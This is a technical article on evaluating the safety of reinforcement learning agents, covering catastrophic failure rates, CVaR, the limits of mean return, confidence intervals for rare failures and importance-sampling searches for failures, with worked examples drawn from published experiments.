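EVAC crossed the limit least often but had the largest average overshoot. If that average covers only the steps beyond the limit, as the description suggests, multiplying it by the frequency gives the average excess over all steps, which is about 0.012 for EVAC and at least 0.031 for the others. By this measure, EVAC's lower frequency outweighed its larger overshoot.

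On Hopper, failure frequency and CVaR ranked RAAC-TD3 and RAAC-DDPG in opposite orders. RAAC-TD3 crossed the limit in 11% of steps and RAAC-DDPG in 56%, but RAAC-TD3 had the lower, and therefore worse, CVaR (50 compared with 81). RAAC-DDPG's CVaR had a standard deviation of 80 across five trained agents, so the difference in CVaR may be due to chance.

CVaR also separated some methods only weakly in a navigation task where a robot had to get around a hazard. EVAC's robot never entered the hazard and had a CVaR of 1.70, while RAAC-DDPG had a failure rate of 18% and a CVaR of 1.63. The failure rate measured how often the robot entered the hazard, whereas CVaR depended on how this affected its rewards, and entering the hazard rarely led to a penalty.

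The measures in these experiments differ from a count of failed episodes in two ways. The limits apply to individual steps, so 3% could mean a few violations in every episode or many violations in a few episodes. Somavaji NS and colleagues also define CVaR on the distribution of discounted returns that the agent's own network predicts, which may not match the returns the agent actually gets.

### The whole curve

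An evaluator who plots failure frequency against the threshold can read all the other measures from the curve. To find the 10% quantile, an evaluator looks for the threshold at which the frequency passes 10%. The expected shortfall below τ is the area under the curve to the left of τ. For the ordinary agent, the frequency is 2% for thresholds between −100 and 20 and 5% from there to 40, so the area is

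0.02 × 120 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.4,

which matches the value in the first table. CVaR then follows from the quantile and the shortfall.

If one agent's curve is never above another's, that agent does at least as well on all five measures in the first table (though not necessarily on mean depth), whatever threshold or share is chosen. When the curves cross, which agent does better depends on that choice. The baseline fails less often than the cautious agent for thresholds up to 10, and more often for thresholds above 10 and up to 75.

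The areas under these two curves up to a threshold of 40 are almost equal, at 0.3 for the baseline and 0.28 for the cautious agent. By this measure, two episodes at −100 are slightly less bad than ten episodes at 10. That is reasonable if points represent money and the owner can absorb the losses, but not if a return of −100 means a serious injury. An evaluator can give deep failures more weight by squaring each distance below the threshold before averaging. The result is 9 for the baseline and 39.2 for the cautious agent, which makes the baseline look much safer. Squaring is appropriate if one shortfall of 140 points does more harm than several smaller shortfalls with the same total.

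## Why mean return can misjudge a cautious agent

The ordinary agent in the worked example has a mean return almost 20 points higher than the cautious agent's, but also ten times as many catastrophic failures. An evaluator who ranks the two by mean return would pick the more dangerous one. The same can happen with real agents when caution slightly lowers the return in most episodes, helps only in rare ones, and prevents harm that the rewards understate.

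### A small cost in most episodes

Excluding catastrophes, the ordinary agent earns 95,600 points over its 1,000 episodes and the cautious agent earns 73,870, so caution lowers the total by 21,730 points. The cautious agent also has 18 fewer catastrophes, but at −100 points each, avoiding them recovers only 1,800 points. That leaves it 19,930 points behind, or about 20 per episode.

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in experiments. They trained agents in a range of simulated environments, then let them adapt to a new one over a few episodes. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and steering a car around a corner. Their most successful cautious agent did slightly worse than the alternatives when the new pole or car resembled those in training, but better when the pole was much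 longer or the car much wider. A test with only familiar poles and cars would have missed this advantage and shown only the agent's slightly worse performance.

The digit task of Mohammedalamen and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how common unfamiliar situations must be before caution raises the mean. On ordinary digits, all their agents were between 96.9% and 99.4% accurate, so caution lowered the mean reward by at most about 0.025 points per image. Suppose some test images show clothing and a wrong guess on these earns 0 (the researchers defined no rewards for clothing). The most cautious agent asked for help, worth 0.25, on up to 89% of the clothing images, so it would earn about 0.22 points more per clothing image than a conventional agent. If fewer than about one image in ten showed clothing, the conventional agent could still have the higher mean.

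### Rewards that understate the harm

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a way to check whether a reward function takes crashes seriously enough. People prefer a successful trip to leaving the car idle, and leaving it idle to a crash. At some crash probability p, a reward function therefore makes driving and idling equally good:

p = (G_success − G_idle) / (G_success − G_crash).

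The paper converts p into kilometres per collision and compares the result with the risk that people accept. This comparison revealed problems in two published reward functions that had passed a simpler test.

In the worked example, a perfect episode scores 100, doing nothing scores 0 and a catastrophe scores −100, so p = 100 / 200 = 50%. An agent that ends half its episodes in catastrophe and completes the rest perfectly therefore has the same mean return as one that does nothing. Treating the two as equally good may be acceptable if a catastrophe is a lost parcel, but not if it is an injured person.

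Some rewards don't distinguish a catastrophe from a harmless failure at all. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used a simplified version of CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. The coin is worth +5, while falling into lava and running out of time both score −5. The researchers considered running out of time an acceptable failure and falling into lava an unacceptable catastrophe. If an agent solves a share s of the levels, its mean return is

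5s − 5(1 − s) = 10s − 5,

whether it spent the other levels standing still or falling into lava. They therefore reported the share of levels that ended in catastrophe separately from the share solved.

### If catastrophes had the right price

A defender of mean return can reply that the rewards are at fault. If a catastrophe's score reflected its true harm, the mean would include that harm, weighted by how often it occurs. In the worked example, the two agents have the same mean, about 71.5, when a catastrophe scores −21,730 / 18 ≈ −1,207 instead of −100. If it scores any lower, the cautious agent has the higher mean.

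| Return in a catastrophe | Baseline's mean | Ordinary agent's mean | Cautious agent's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 57.7 | 93.6 | 73.7 |
| −1,000 | 57.7 | 75.6 | 71.9 |
| −2,000 | 57.7 | 55.6 | 69.9 |
| −10,000 | 57.7 | −104.4 | 53.9 |
| −1,000,000 | 57.7 | −19,904.4 | −1,926.1 |

This reply is correct but incomplete. If everyone agrees on how to score a catastrophe, we can use the mean to judge whether the added safety is worth the return given up for it, which we can't do with a failure rate. The mean can also show that the cautious agent isn't cautious enough, since the baseline has the best mean once a catastrophe scores below about −8,085.

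But the right score for a catastrophe is hard to guess. By the indifference test, even a score of −1,207 makes a 7.7% risk of catastrophe as good as doing nothing. An owner who would rather switch the agent off than accept more than one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes has to set the score at about −1,000,000. Each agent's mean is then close to its catastrophe rate multiplied by −1,000,000, so the corrected mean is roughly the catastrophe rate in different units.

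People who disagree about what score a catastrophe should get can still use the same test results if the evaluator reports catastrophes separately. If that score is x, the ordinary agent's mean return is 95.6 + 0.02x and the cautious agent's is 73.87 + 0.002x. Readers can't derive these formulas from the means of 93.6 and 73.67 alone.

### Harm that can't be undone

The agent starts each test episode afresh, even after a catastrophe. Outside a simulator, the first catastrophe may destroy the robot or lead its owner to withdraw it for good. The agent then also loses all the return it would have earned afterwards, and the mean over test episodes does not include that loss.

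Suppose an agent has a mean return of m per episode, and a share q of its episodes end in a catastrophe that stops it permanently. Its expected total return, up to and including that catastrophe, is m / q. For the ordinary agent this is 93.6 / 0.02 = 4,680, and for the cautious agent it is 73.67 / 0.002 = 36,835. The cautious agent's total is almost eight times as large, even though a catastrophe still scores only −100. Its expected total is higher from the 29th episode on. Its chance of completing 100 episodes without a catastrophe is 82%, compared with 13% for the ordinary agent.

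The expected total over a whole deployment is also a mean, so someone who favors using means can accept this calculation. But evaluators usually report the mean return per episode instead, and calculating the expected total requires the catastrophe rate.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build irreversibility into the agent's objective. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. The payoff μₜ in round t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has occurred so far. The agent maximises the product

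μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is the probability of getting through all T rounds. Suppose one policy has a payoff of 0.99 in each of 100 rounds, while another has a payoff of 1 in 99 rounds and 0 in the last. Both have a sum of 99 and a mean of 0.99. But the product is about 0.37 for the steady policy and 0 for the other, which is certain to end in catastrophe.

Learning theorists usually ask only that an agent's average shortfall per round shrink towards zero. One fatal mistake in a million rounds hardly affects that average. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total shortfall to approach zero, where the total shortfall is the product of the mentor's per-round payoffs minus the product of the agent's.

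They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid this while still asking less often if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless. Under these conditions, their algorithm also meets an equally strict standard for the sum of payoffs. The crucial difference from ordinary learning theory is therefore the limit on total rather than average loss.

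Penalties for other harms are difficult to set because people disagree about how much return would make up for them. Some people would say that no number of fast deliveries makes up for a death. For them, an agent's catastrophe rate must be low enough before its mean return matters at all. A harm can also lack a penalty because nobody foresaw it, as with the obstacles on the road in the driving test of Mohammedalamen and colleagues.

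### When the average looks safe

Average cost can mislead as much as average return, and can make a dangerous agent look cautious. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard safe reinforcement learning methods on simulated navigation tasks. Each method tries to keep expected cost per episode within a budget of 25. After each training run, Tetteh and Fleming ran the final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs, which is CVaR applied to costs.

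The results for PointGoal1, the only task on which they report all five methods, were:

| Method | Training runs | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO is the only method whose mean cost is within the budget. Yet its worst episodes have an average cost of 139, more than five times the budget and higher than for three of the other methods. Its remaining episodes average less than 6. CPO also has the lowest return, so an evaluator can't treat a low return as a sign of caution either. With so few training runs and only ten tail episodes per run, small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

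Mean return is even less informative here because the reward doesn't include the cost. In a separate comparison, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting. As the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, mean return stayed near 27, but the share of episodes within the budget fell from 90% to 62% to 34%, and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, safe episodes had an average return of 4.9, and unsafe ones had about twice that.

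### When stricter limits help

Tetteh and Fleming also tried four ways of making the constraints stricter:

- In states that a network predicts to be safe, the agent seeks reward. In all others, it tries to reduce the predicted risk.
- The agent keeps track of how much of its cost budget is left, and a penalty replaces its reward once the budget runs out.
- The weight on cost rises when the worst of the latest training episodes are too costly.
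- A network predicts a range of future costs for each action, and the agent receives a penalty based on the highest of them.

None of these methods worked on PointGoal1. As the limits became stricter, return fell towards 0, but the average cost of the worst 10% stayed above about 130 and often rose. In the PointButton1 navigation task, where only the last two methods were tested, return stayed near 0 and the average cost of the worst 10% was still between 200 and 420. These agents lost almost all their reward without becoming safe. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, but their experiments don't establish the cause.

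The results were much better for simulated robots that have to move without exceeding a speed limit, where each step above the limit adds 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming adapted an earlier method into one they call OQ-SAC. It trains several networks to predict reward and several to predict a range of possible costs. It then maximises predicted reward minus a fixed weight times the average of the highest cost predictions. During training, it also tries actions that look promising under optimistic predictions, which helps it find behaviour that is both safe and rewarding.

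In this table, each entry gives the mean return, followed by the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes in brackets:

| Robot | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 (0) | 3,255 (597) | 3,146 (581) |
| Hopper | 877 (1.0) | 1,164 (97) | 517 (18) |
| Ant | 2,656 (0.9) | 2,909 (6.1) | 171 (15) |
| Walker2d | 1,617 (10.7) | 1,273 (6.8) | 551 (54) |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, ranking the three methods by mean return puts OQ-SAC last, 9% to 12% below the others, even though it is the only one whose worst episodes stay within the budget. The ranking is uncertain, though, because SAC-Lagrangian's return had a standard deviation of 2,757 over only three training runs. On Ant, both OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the budget in every run, so choosing the one with the higher return is reasonable.

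Caution doesn't have to lower mean return. On Hopper, a version of OQ-SAC that penalises average cost instead of tail cost had a return of 1,246, higher than SAC-Lagrangian's 1,164, and the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes was only 0.5. An agent can therefore have a safe tail even if its training doesn't penalise tail cost directly. Training SAC-Lagrangian with a stricter cost target also produced a safe tail, but on HalfCheetah the best safe version had a return of only 1,693, and this was a single training run.

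Tetteh and Fleming found safe tails only where episodes that were both safe and rewarding were common. All of OQ-SAC's episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d were within the budget, with median returns above 2,900 in the policies they examined. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high-return. However, the tasks with safe tails all involved speed limits, while the rest involved navigation, so another difference between the tasks could explain the result.

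### How cautious agents work

Some cautious agents learn to recognise catastrophes, while others treat uncertain rewards as if they will be low. Kenton and colleagues studied the first kind in small grid worlds with one goal and one square of lava. They trained a blocker on the agent's own experience, labelling each action by whether it led straight into lava. During testing, if the blocker predicted that the agent's preferred action would be catastrophic, the agent tried its next choice. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended.

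They also trained nine copies of the agent and averaged their estimates of each action's value, so that one copy's overestimate of a move into lava mattered less. Both changes reduced catastrophes in unfamiliar grids. The standard agent still failed to avoid them after training on 1,000 grids. With more than 100 training grids, however, the blocker also reduced the share of grids the agent solved, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

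In CoinRun, averaging over several agents gave no clear improvement. A fatal jump begins several steps before the agent lands in the lava, and the agent can't change where it lands once it is in mid-air. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the work, suspects that combining agents also made the actions less consistent from one step to the next. Disagreement among the agents did help to predict a catastrophe, so it could be used as a signal to call a human. But it helped most when the catastrophe was one step away, which is too late to undo a jump.

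Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of caution. Their agents use a group of neural networks to predict many possible outcomes of each plan. One agent scores a plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards. The other takes the average predicted reward and subtracts a penalty for the predicted probability of catastrophe.

Penalising catastrophes worked better than being pessimistic about reward. When a simulated runner had a disabled front foot, the agent that penalised catastrophes reached a return of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for an agent without caution and 750 for the pessimistic agent. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, the pessimistic agent dropped them more often than either of the others. Low predicted reward seems to have been a poor predictor of drops.

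Zhang and colleagues measured return as the best result among the first episodes in the new environment, usually ten. This measure can be high even when nine of the ten episodes end in a crash, so they also counted catastrophes. But nearly every method dropped the longest pole in nearly every episode, so the count didn't show that the cautious agents kept it up for longer and therefore earned more.

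Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2025) built a cautious agent that plans for the k worst of N reward predictions. They train 2,000 reward networks, then improve the policy over 100 rounds. Each round shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more under the k worst predictions.

In an invented example, three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for labelling a picture of a boot as a 3, and all three predict 0.25 for asking for help. The average prediction for the label is 0.33, so a conventional agent chooses it. With k = 1, the algorithm uses the network that predicts 0, so the agent asks for help. When a single policy has to cover many pictures, a network that predicts a low reward for labelling the boot may predict a high one for labelling a coat. The worst network for the whole collection then gives less pessimistic predictions for each picture, which is why the agent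 asked for help less often.

In another of their tasks, no action is obviously the safe one. The agent chooses a digit a from 0 to 9, earns a + 1 if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. When all digits are equally common, a blind guess has the same expected reward whatever the digit:

(1/10)(a + 1) − (9/10)(a + 2)/9 = −0.1.

A guess of 0 can win 1 or lose 0.22, while a guess of 9 can win 10 or lose 1.22. Here, we can distinguish a cautious guesser from a reckless one by the digits they choose, but not by their mean reward. When shown clothing, the more cautious agents chose lower digits on average. In a version where help was only sometimes available, they asked for it when they could and otherwise chose low digits.

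In the driving game, some of the networks had learned to predict a penalty for any obstacle, on or off the road. The cautious agents drove more slowly because they gave weight to these predictions.

The method needs a separate entry for every possible situation, and it assumes that the effects of the agent's actions are known exactly, so only the rewards are uncertain. The paper opens with the example of a car that encounters snow for the first time. The agent can represent uncertainty about whether driving fast on snow is worthwhile, but not about whether the brakes will work.

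### Guarantees about value and events

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor when it expects a bad outcome, and it has separate guarantees for performance and safety. The performance guarantee concerns value, the expected discounted reward from a given step onwards. For any small ε > 0, the agent's value may be at least ε below its best mentor's at some steps. The expected number of these steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so their expected share of all T steps approaches zero as T increases.

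This has the same weakness as a mean. For T = 1 million, T^(2/3) is 10,000, so this rate of growth is compatible with thousands of bad steps. Under the theorem, a slow delivery also counts the same as a crash that lowers value by the same amount.

The mentor's share of steps can take a long time to approach zero. At step t, the agent hands control to the mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for a run of ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the probability at the millionth step is 1% and the run lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor acts about 70% of the time. Its share falls to about 4% after a trillion steps. Until then, the mentor may account for much of the agent's good results.

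The safety guarantee concerns events. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can recognise a certain event in the agent's history. If the worst reward the agent considers possible is −L, and

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for some constant C, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes the event before a mentor has caused it. The limit doesn't depend on the event's probability or on the average reward. But each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L, and since the theorem doesn't give C, an evaluator can't calculate L from it.

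A larger L also makes the agent more conservative. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve something its mentors couldn't, even if that would be harmless. This can keep its mean return below that of a less cautious agent. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, so the size of this gap is unknown.

The agent hands over control when its pessimistic prediction reaches −1. This value can't serve as a failure threshold for actual returns, because true rewards are never negative and no episode would fall below it, however badly the agent behaved. The number of handovers isn't a failure rate either, since the agent may hand over control only because it is in an unfamiliar situation.

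### The agent that does nothing

Even if failure rates matter more than mean return, an agent that does nothing can still have a high failure rate. In the worked example, the idle policy's return of 0 is below the threshold of 40 for major failures, so all its episodes are major failures. It has no catastrophic failures, compared with the cautious agent's 0.2%, because its return is not below the catastrophic threshold of 0.

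The major failure rate detects the idle policy only because its threshold is based on the baseline's usual returns. A count of harmful events would miss this policy, because an agent that never moves never touches lava in the grid worlds of Kenton and colleagues and never hits anything in the driving game. Kenton and colleagues therefore also reported the share of grids solved. Distance travelled would serve the same purpose in the driving game.

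Trained agents can come close to this extreme. Tetteh and Fleming tested another risk-averse method, WCSAC, on Ant. Its worst 10% of episodes were within the cost budget in every training run, but its mean return was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC, which also passed on tail cost.

An agent that achieves almost nothing can also be dangerous. With two hazards in PointGoal1, one agent had a mean return of −0.4 and stayed within the cost budget of 25 in 94 of 100 episodes. Yet its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 116. Four of those ten were within the budget, so the other six must have averaged at least about 177.

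Readers therefore have to consider failure rates together with return. Tetteh and Fleming compare the tails of policies with similar mean returns on the same task. Another option is to set a minimum mean return and compare catastrophic failure rates only among the policies that reach it. If the minimum in the worked example is the baseline's mean of 57.7, the idle policy is excluded and the cautious agent ranks above the ordinary one. But the baseline ranks above both because it had no catastrophic failures. Whether the cautious agent's extra 16 points per episode are worth two catastrophes in 1,000 depends on how bad a catastrophe is, which this rule doesn't take into account.

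## Estimating failure rates and reporting them

In the worked example, the cautious agent's catastrophic failure rate of 0.2% comes from two catastrophes in 1,000 episodes. If 0.2% is its true rate, another 1,000 episodes would contain no catastrophes about 14% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how far the true rate could be from the observed one.

### Intervals for 2 and 20 failures

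Suppose episodes are independent and each fails with the same probability p. The number of failures K in n episodes then follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This formula gives an exact 95% interval for the failure rate, called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number or more is 2.5%. For 2 failures in 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. For 20 failures, it runs from 1.2% to 3.1%.

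The cautious agent's true rate could thus be more than three times its observed rate, while the ordinary agent's is at most about one and a half times its observed rate. Relative precision depends mainly on the number of failures, so even a long test of a very safe agent can give an imprecise estimate. A common shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. For 2 failures it gives −0.08% to 0.48%, which includes negative rates and sets the upper limit too low.

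The two agents' intervals don't overlap, so the ordinary agent almost certainly has catastrophes more often than the cautious one. The comparison between the cautious agent and the baseline is less certain. The cautious agent had two catastrophes and the baseline had none, but if their true rates were equal, the cautious agent would have both catastrophes a quarter of the time.

The evidence on major failures is stronger. The baseline had 10 and the cautious agent had 2. The intervals for their failure rates overlap slightly (0.5% to 1.8% and 0.02% to 0.72%), but if the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove that two policies are equally safe.

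These calculations fail if the agent keeps learning during the test, if damage carries over from one episode to the next, or if many episodes repeat the same few starts.

### What a clean test rules out

In a test of 100 episodes, the cautious agent would have no catastrophes 82% of the time, and the ordinary agent would have none 13% of the time. If an evaluator tested each agent for 100 episodes, the ordinary agent would have the same number of catastrophes as the cautious one, or fewer, about 19% of the time.

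A clean test still sets a limit on the failure rate. With no failures in n episodes, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 100 episodes without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.95%. A two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, has an upper end of 3.6%, so the evaluator should state which kind the report uses. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% or higher with the one-sided bound takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

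If one of those episodes fails, the evaluator needs about 4,750 in total to rule out the same rate. But the evaluator has to fix the length of the test in advance. If an evaluator plans 3,000 episodes but extends the test to 4,750 whenever exactly one fails, an agent whose true failure rate is 0.1% has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that judges the harm of one accident equal to the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The paper concludes that showing the car is safe enough would take at least 100 million test miles. By the formula above, 100 million miles without an accident would give only 63% confidence, and reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 million.

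The paper's appendix also mistakenly puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes above 50%. The formula beside it gives about 14%. That 14% applies to the 100-episode test of the ordinary agent, because its failure rate p is 0.02 and 2/0.02 = 100.

### Variation between training runs

A binomial interval describes one trained policy, so a claim about a training method needs several training runs.

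Suppose the evaluator trains the ordinary agent five times, runs each policy for 200 episodes and counts 20 catastrophes in total. If each policy has four, the method is fairly consistent. If one policy has all 20, it fails in 10% of its episodes, and the other four may be much safer. The binomial interval for the 1,000 episodes is 1.2% to 3.1% in both cases.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) found such uneven results in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, where they trained agents to defend simulated computer networks, with 25 training runs for each reward function. In one test on a network of 50 machines, agents trained with a simple reward for keeping every machine safe averaged 1.36 compromised machines per step. But 23 of the 25 agents had none, so the other two must have averaged about 17.

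Resampling by run takes this variation into account. For the five runs above, the evaluator:

1. draws five runs at random from the five, so that some may appear twice and others not at all;
2. keeps all 200 episodes of each drawn run and calculates the overall failure rate;
3. repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

If one run has all 20 catastrophes, the interval is 0% to 6%, much wider than the binomial one. If each run has four, every draw gives 2% and the interval has no width. This understates the uncertainty, because each run's count also depends on chance. The evaluator can correct for this by also resampling 200 episodes with replacement from each selected run.

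Resampling can't make up for too few runs. If one training run in five produces a bad policy, a test of five runs contains no bad policy about a third of the time. Resampling also gives an interval of zero width when a test has no failures, so the evaluator still needs the limit for failure-free tests.

### Shared starting states

When an evaluator runs two policies from the same starting states, only the starts where exactly one policy fails count as evidence of a difference. If the policies are equally reliable, either one is equally likely to be the one that fails at each of these starts. Under that assumption, McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

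Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, used shared starts to test CALF-Wrapper, a program that switches between a learned policy with no guarantees and a fallback policy that is known to reach a goal eventually, though often with a lower return. At each step, the wrapper uses the learned policy if its estimated value has risen enough since the last recorded level. Otherwise it chooses between the two policies at random, picking the learned one less often over time.

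In one task, the policy has to bring a pendulum upright and keep it there. The best-trained of three learned policies failed from 23 of 100 starts, while the wrapper in its "Guarded" setting failed from none. If the two were equally reliable, all 23 starts where their results differ would favour the same one in about 1 in 4 million tests.

In the "Almost Open" setting, which relies more on the learned policy, the wrapper failed from 16 starts, compared with the learned policy's 23. If the learned policy also failed from all 16 of those starts, the results differ at seven starts, all in the wrapper's favour, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 1.6% of the time. If the failures don't overlap at all, the results differ at 39 starts, split 23 to 16 in the wrapper's favour, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 34% of the time. The two failure rates don't show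 how much the failures overlap, so a report should also give the number of starts from which both policies failed.

### A threshold estimated from baseline episodes

A threshold set at a quantile of the baseline's returns has sampling error of its own. With 1,000 baseline episodes, the true 5th percentile probably lies between the 37th and 64th lowest returns. In the worked example, all the returns in this range are 40, so the threshold is reliable.

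With only 20 baseline episodes, the estimated 5th percentile is the lowest return. That return would be 40 about 70% of the time, 10 about 18% of the time and 60 about 12% of the time. A threshold of 10 gives the ordinary agent 20 major failures in its 1,000 episodes instead of 50, and a threshold of 60 gives the cautious agent 30 major failures instead of 2.

To include the threshold's sampling error in the intervals, the evaluator can also resample the baseline episodes, recalculate the threshold each time and recount the agents' failures. This isn't necessary if the threshold wasn't estimated from the baseline episodes, for example if it was fixed at the return from doing nothing.

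Estimating the baseline's own failure rate requires episodes that were not used to set the threshold. If the threshold is the 50th lowest of 1,000 distinct baseline returns, exactly 49 of those returns lie below it, so the failure rate on those episodes is 4.9% for any baseline.

On new episodes, the share of baseline returns below this threshold would usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%, or between about 1.6% and 10% if the threshold came from only 100 episodes. In the worked example, ties made the baseline's rate 1%, but that figure also came from the episodes used to set the threshold, and it could not have reached 5%.

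### Searching for rare failures

When failures are very rare, an evaluator can search for the situations that cause them. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues did this for two simulated agents, one that drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and one that controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, although it had trained for fewer than 300,000. An evaluator would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

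The method first trains a failure predictor on data from half-trained agents, which provide many more failures than the finished agent could. During training, Uesato and colleagues recorded each episode's starting state, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration and whether the agent failed. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often. They then trained a neural network to estimate f(x), the probability that the agent fails from start x.

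The predictor may overestimate how often the finished agent fails, but this matters little if it ranks the starts correctly by difficulty. Doubling every predicted probability, for example, would change neither the search nor the final estimate.

To find a single failure, the evaluator draws many random starts, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted failure risk f(x), and repeats this until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 starts at a time for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid. Screening these starts takes little computation because running the predictor is much faster than running a full episode.

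To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator draws a random start, accepts it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only from accepted starts. If the predictor is accurate, the square root gives the estimate with the least variance. Difficult starts are now overrepresented, so the raw failure rate is far too high. Reweighting corrects this:

p̂ = (Z / T) × Σₜ Cₜ / √f(Xₜ).

Here T is the number of test episodes, Xₜ is the start of episode t, and Cₜ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can calculate Z, the average of √f(x) over many random starts x, without running the agent.

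In an invented example, 99% of starts are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01%, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of 9%. The true failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09 ≈ 0.1%.

The evaluator accepts 1% of easy starts and 30% of hard ones, so Z = 0.0129 and hard starts make up 23% of the test. The agent fails about 21 times in 1,000 test episodes, compared with about once in 1,000 ordinary episodes. Each failure from a hard start counts as 0.0129 / 0.3 = 0.043 failures, and each failure from an easy start counts as 0.0129 / 0.01 = 1.29. On average, the weighted total is 1 failure per 1,000 episodes, which is the correct rate of 0.1%. The estimate is about as precise as one from 6,000 ordinary episodes.

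In this example, only about one such test in 13 includes a failure from an easy start. A test that does will give an estimate near 0.22%, while the others will typically give estimates near 0.09%. If the predictor badly underestimates the risk of some starts, most tests will underestimate the failure rate and a few will greatly overestimate it.

These were the results in 2018:

| Number of episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
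|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random starts (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows had to be within a factor of 3 of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor saved much less work here than in the search, by a factor of 14 for the car and 34 for the humanoid. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

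A simpler method, which reran the starts that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid. For one agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but could still fall from others.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. By the end of random testing, 36 had never failed, so random testing couldn't rank them. With the predictor, they could select a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select. The last version wasn't the most reliable, so an evaluator can't assume that failure rates keep falling as training continues.

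The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its weaker predecessors, so it could miss failures of an entirely new kind. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using the result of those tests if they reveal several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They could check their own estimates only because they worked in simulators, where they ran 20 million random episodes for the humanoid.

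### Sampling for CVaR

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that chooses situations throughout an episode instead of only at its start. The method assumes that an evaluator can put a simulator in any state, take a chosen action and record the reward and the next state. The evaluator uses many such samples to build a model of the task, then calculates from it the distribution of returns and its CVaR, the average return over the worst episodes.

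It is hard to decide which state–action pairs to sample most, because a common situation may have a predictable outcome, while a rare one may determine how bad the worst episodes are. The method first samples every pair equally in a small pilot and fits a provisional model. It then calculates how much each pair's outcome affects CVaR and how much this effect varies from sample to sample. Pairs with more variable effects get more of the remaining samples. The final estimate uses only the samples taken after the pilot.

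If σ_g is the standard deviation of the effect for pair g, and n_g is the number of samples from it, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

Σ_g σ_g² / n_g.

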